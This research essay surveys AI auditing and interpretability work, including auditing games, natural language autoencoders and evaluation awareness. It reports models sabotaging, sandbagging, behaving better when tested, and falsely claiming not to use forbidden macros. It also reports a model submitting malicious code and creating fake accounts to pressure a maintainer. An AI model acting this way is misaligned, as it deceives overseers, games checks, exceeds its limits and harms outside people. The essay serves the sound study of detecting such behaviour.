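The January 2026 audit relied on behavioral evidence to catch Anthropic's three planted saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues had an automated auditor produce about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the five models. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs by itself. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but its overall reports on the other two saboteurs left it out. Even the harmless models in this experiment misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, and a few transcripts of sabotage barely affected the average scores. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behavior. If the harmless models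 had behaved as well as the commercial version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify the saboteurs.

One transcript shows how much the saboteurs' openness helped the researcher. In a test scenario, an employee demanded that a model deploy another AI system without authorization. The model correctly refused, which would have counted in its favor if it hadn't written in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. It added that if this was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more autonomy for sabotage later.

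### Models that behave well whenever people watch

Defenders of Anthropic's argument can reply that these experiments studied the wrong kind of model. Every AuditBench model still showed its planted behavior after training, and some, such as the models trained to flatter users, showed it in ordinary conversation. Nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide their sabotage. Success at finding visible misbehavior provides little evidence about how to catch a model that behaves well whenever people watch it.

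A reader of Nanda's essay argued that AI companies work hard to make their products sound friendly, while researchers put much less effort into what their test models say. A commercial model's words might therefore reveal less than a test model's, and its internals comparatively more. Nanda replied that he had tried to suggest behavioral methods that could work despite this pressure. Behavioral methods can fail even on test models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), standard behavioral techniques never detected a narrow planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom it favored.

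The sandbagging game comes closer to Amodei's case, because one team set out to fool the other. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a secret signal. One of these, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes resembled those of a model that was actually weaker. The auditors had 160 person-hours, relied mainly on behavioral methods, and classified only one of the five models correctly. They concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. They were at least 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, including one that was a copy of their trusted reference model, padded to look larger.

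Probes for deception did better. Their readings were clearly higher for Cedar across many tasks, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them. The auditors had some reason for doubt, because the probes also reacted to harmless quirks, such as double negatives, that the opposing team had trained into some models. The probes failed on the other sandbagger. The rules also gave the probes an advantage, because the opposing team could train models to defeat behavioral tests but not white-box detectors. Amodei recommends much the same restriction when he advises developers to keep the scan out of training.

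The most effective method was further training. In a second round, the auditors could train the models on correct answers, and a single correct answer was enough to raise Cedar's scores sharply and reveal that it was sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. Some harmless models also improved, so a jump in scores doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers may find it more practical to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Removing a hidden objective is harder, since developers may not know which situations call for corrected behavior.

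Even Cedar may not be deceptive in the sense that matters. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead doesn't meet this definition, because it misleads predators by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that Cedar may likewise have learned a reflex, with no conception of itself as underperforming. A tool that fails on Cedar might therefore work on a model that is scheming, and the reverse is also possible.

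This makes Anthropic's argument very hard to test. To find out whether interpretability catches deceivers that behavioral tests miss, researchers need models that pass the tests but are known to be strategic deceivers. If they plant the deception, they may have planted only a reflex. If they wait for a real case, they will probably learn of it because the model did or wrote something incriminating, so it won't be a model that behaves well whenever people watch. Experiments such as AuditBench therefore can't refute the argument, and researchers can't yet show that a scan would do what Amodei hopes. The earlier calculation used detection rates of 50% and 90%, but nobody currently knows how to measure the rate for a real scan.

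Smith and colleagues discuss some partial remedies. Researchers can vary a scenario to see whether a model adjusts to what its audience believes, as a bluffing poker player would. They can also use a model's chain of thought to decide which examples are deceptive, a method Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models. But a detector developed on those examples would still have to work on models that don't write down their plans.

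## Newer tools that read what a model does not say

The sparse autoencoders in the 2025 game were of little use without the training data. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that translates a model's activations into English, so an auditor can read them without searching that data. Anthropic has used it in pre-deployment audits of two of its most capable models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

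### How a natural language autoencoder works

The tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor uses only those paragraphs to produce an estimate of the activation. Researchers can't grade the text for accuracy because nobody knows what a given activation encodes. They grade the reconstruction instead, reasoning that if another model can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must have captured much of it.

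Fraser-Taliente and colleagues define the reconstruction error as

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's text, $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations and texts. Training adjusts both models to make $L$ smaller. The reconstructor learns from the correct activations, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error, earning more reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction.

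To put the error on a readable scale, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{share of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. Nanda worries that whatever sparse autoencoders leave out could matter, and that worry applies here too.

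The formula does not require readable text, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This keeps the text in English but may build Claude's guesses into the tool. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

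They also checked whether the text describes anything that affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 is given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it," it normally rhymes it with "rabbit," and the tool's text mentions rabbits before the second line begins. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme that fitted the edit.

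### Playing the 2025 game without the training data

For the rerun of the auditing game, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original experiment. It could talk to the planted Haiku model and, depending on the run, use a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. The researchers trained both autoencoders on generic text that left out the invented documents. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

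Anthropic reported that, without the training data, auditors with the new tool won 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors with other tools won less than 3% of the time. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and applied the tool to the reply. The tool's output described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. As in July 2025, the sparse autoencoder had no feature that connected the chocolate to the other habits. The new tool helped auditors explain the habits they had already seen, which was the harder part of the game, but it didn't help them find many more.

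A success rate of one in seven or eight is still low. It is close to the 13% that a single AI investigator achieved in July 2025, but that investigator had the training data, and the two set-ups are too different to compare directly. The new tool also improved results for auditors who could search all the training data. They did worse than auditors who could search only the pretraining text, because they tended to assume the problem came from later training and looked for it there.

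The rerun favored the tool in two ways. The researchers thought the old grading rules undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. They also trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained it on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its text mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

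The verbalizer starts as a copy of the planted model, which was trained on the invented documents, and its text sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study. The auditor no longer needs access to the documents, but the verbalizer's words still come from them. A model whose objective came from ordinary training might have no written description of it to draw on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger may be unable to state the trigger even when other white-box methods can detect it.

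A verbalizer copied from a deceptive model might also lie about that model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it may be honest even when the original would not be, because training rewards it only for text that helps rebuild the activation. The game offers some support for this, since the planted model had learned to hide its reasons and a verbalizer made from it still revealed them. But that model had learned to hide them in conversation with users, and a strategic deceiver that understood how the tool works would be a harder case.

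### Suspecting a test without saying so

In one Anthropic safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. The tool's text for that run, however, included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

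To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran the tool on 50 random points in each of the model's responses and had another model check the resulting text for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test. They flagged a response if they found even one sign. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, they flagged 16% of responses, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

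These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested. If the signs were spread evenly over all the responses, checking 100 points instead of 50 would raise the 16% to about 29%. On the blackmail test, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because 50 points out of several thousand can easily miss a short remark. Even when the researchers applied the tool right next to such a remark, the text it produced didn't mention the suspicion.

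Researchers can't observe a model's true beliefs, so they can't check the tool's readings against them. Instead, they can change something that should affect the model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether the readings change too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the activations toward or away from the idea of being tested, the readings rose and fell accordingly. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

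Checks like these are important because a plausible reading is easy to get. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people, and standard statistics found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing every finding against specific alternative explanations.

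If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion does not harm the test. In the document that sets out Claude's intended character, Anthropic asks Claude to behave this way. One small experiment suggests that a recent model does not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 11, 2026), peralice describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the results, which come from a single task, very tentative.

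A difference that large would badly weaken a test. A model that cheats 34% of the time would have less than a 2% chance of completing ten independent runs without cheating. At 7%, the chance would be 48%. A developer would therefore learn much less from ten clean runs if the model had recognized the test than if it had taken the task for real work.

The experiment used no white-box methods. Varying what a model is told can show that suspicion affects its behavior, unless the model already suspects a test in both versions. White-box methods are more useful when the model might suspect a test in both, because they can indicate what it suspected in a particular run.

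An AI investigator with interpretability tools now reviews the transcripts of Anthropic's audits. Another model scores each transcript on whether the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored high for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. We expect a model that recognizes a test to behave better, but it could behave worse if it concludes that nothing in the situation is real.

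### What the model was thinking when it did it

This possibility became pressing in 2026, when Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the test instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Carrying on after realizing that the systems were real would be a much more serious problem than breaking into systems Claude believed were simulated, but the break-in could look the same from outside.

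A fifth case is harder to excuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which it was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, as AISI (2026) described it, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

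Anthropic blamed these incidents partly on poor operational security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Neither fault requires a hidden long-term plan. Anthropic had already reported, in the system card published with Mythos 5 in June, that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was crossing a line. This counts against ignorance as a general explanation of such behavior, though the finding predates the AISI incident and can't show what the model was thinking during it.

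A smaller case from the Opus 4.6 audit shows the change of explanation more fully. Automated behavioral tests had found that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one example, a user gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model's instructions told it to report tool results accurately, but it reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which looks like a cover-up.

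The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, then relied on its own answer. The output referred to deception only at the point where the model gave the answer, and the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked whether the model had relied on its earlier answer with another method that traces how features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

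During its training, Mythos Preview was given a task whose instructions prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that run a stored series of commands. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. The tool's text, which is based on the model's internals, described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. The model's written reasoning contained nothing of the kind, so someone without the tool might have taken the line for a careless leftover.

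Anthropic treats such readings as leads to confirm by other means, because the tool's output includes fabrications. For the rabbit couplet, the output quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. In tests on ordinary passages, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a passage were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the passage, which can be checked against the text. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

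The tool also needs a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for each activation. This makes it impractical to use on every point of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens or to monitor a model throughout its training. Simpler tools need less computation and leave less room for made-up details. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses a single fixed calculation at each layer to show which concepts the model is representing. It can reveal intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, but it produces a list of words instead of an explanation.

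### Is a represented thought a want?

If a tool's text is accurate and mentions deceiving the grader, the model may be planning to do that. It may also be considering the idea in order to reject it, or recalling a story about someone who did it.

The philosopher David Chalmers addresses this problem in a 2025 paper on "propositional interpretability." He wants researchers to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which combine a content, such as that it is raining, with an attitude toward it, such as belief or desire. His long-term aim is "thought logging," a running record of a system's attitudes. Finding a concept in a model's activations is only a start by this standard, because the same concept can be part of a belief, a fear or a wish.

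To win the rerun of the auditing game, the auditor had to show that the model knew its habits exploited errors in reward models, which is a belief rather than an aim. A model that knew all about these errors but had no interest in exploiting them would have much of the same knowledge in its activations. The evidence that the planted model aims to please reward models comes from its behavior, especially its willingness to exploit errors it had only read about.

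Another experiment on Opus 4.6 comes closer to identifying a want. The researchers asked for a random odd number but included a line of code in the instructions suggesting that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number when that line was absent, but when it was present, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The tool's text showed that the model had registered which numbers would earn the reward. The researchers then edited that text to say that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the edit into a change in the model's activations, and applied that change at a single point in the prompt. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, as requested.

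The model's choice changed when the researchers changed its belief about the reward, which suggests that it was after the reward. They needed both the white-box intervention and the behavior to find this out, because the belief by itself doesn't explain the even numbers. A model that cared only about the user's request would have held the same belief and given an odd number.

Even so, the result doesn't show that the model has an objective. Small changes to the prompt, including the size of the reward, altered the result, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model. A want that disappears this easily may be only a response to one odd prompt. To show that a model has a lasting objective, researchers would have to find the same pattern in many unrelated situations, which someone would first have to think of. Olah's worry about the cases nobody thought to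 test therefore applies to white-box experiments too.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced the interpretability team's move away from seeking full understanding. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, along with some basic science.

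Lindsey's reasons are close to Amodei's original argument, but they are based on actual events. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, which may be getting less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigations of real misbehavior also often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Amodei had to imagine a model that conceals its aims, but a model that does more of its reasoning internally poses much the same problem for anyone reading its outputs, whether or not it means to hide anything.

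The change is compatible with Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, because a tool can detect a problem without anyone fully understanding the model. But the published results fall far short of that goal. In May, auditors who had the new tool but no access to the training data missed the planted objective at least 85% of the time, even though the model's odd habits were easy to see.

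Full understanding may also be more achievable than it looked when the two teams moved away from it. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure. In his October 2026 essay, he estimates that around 90% of the neuron responses he examined in Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. The figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. If they hold up, researchers could study a network's own parts without needing a second network to translate them.

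Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have to work out what the whole model is aiming at. But readable neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also compared a model's neurons before and after further training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that the training had added.
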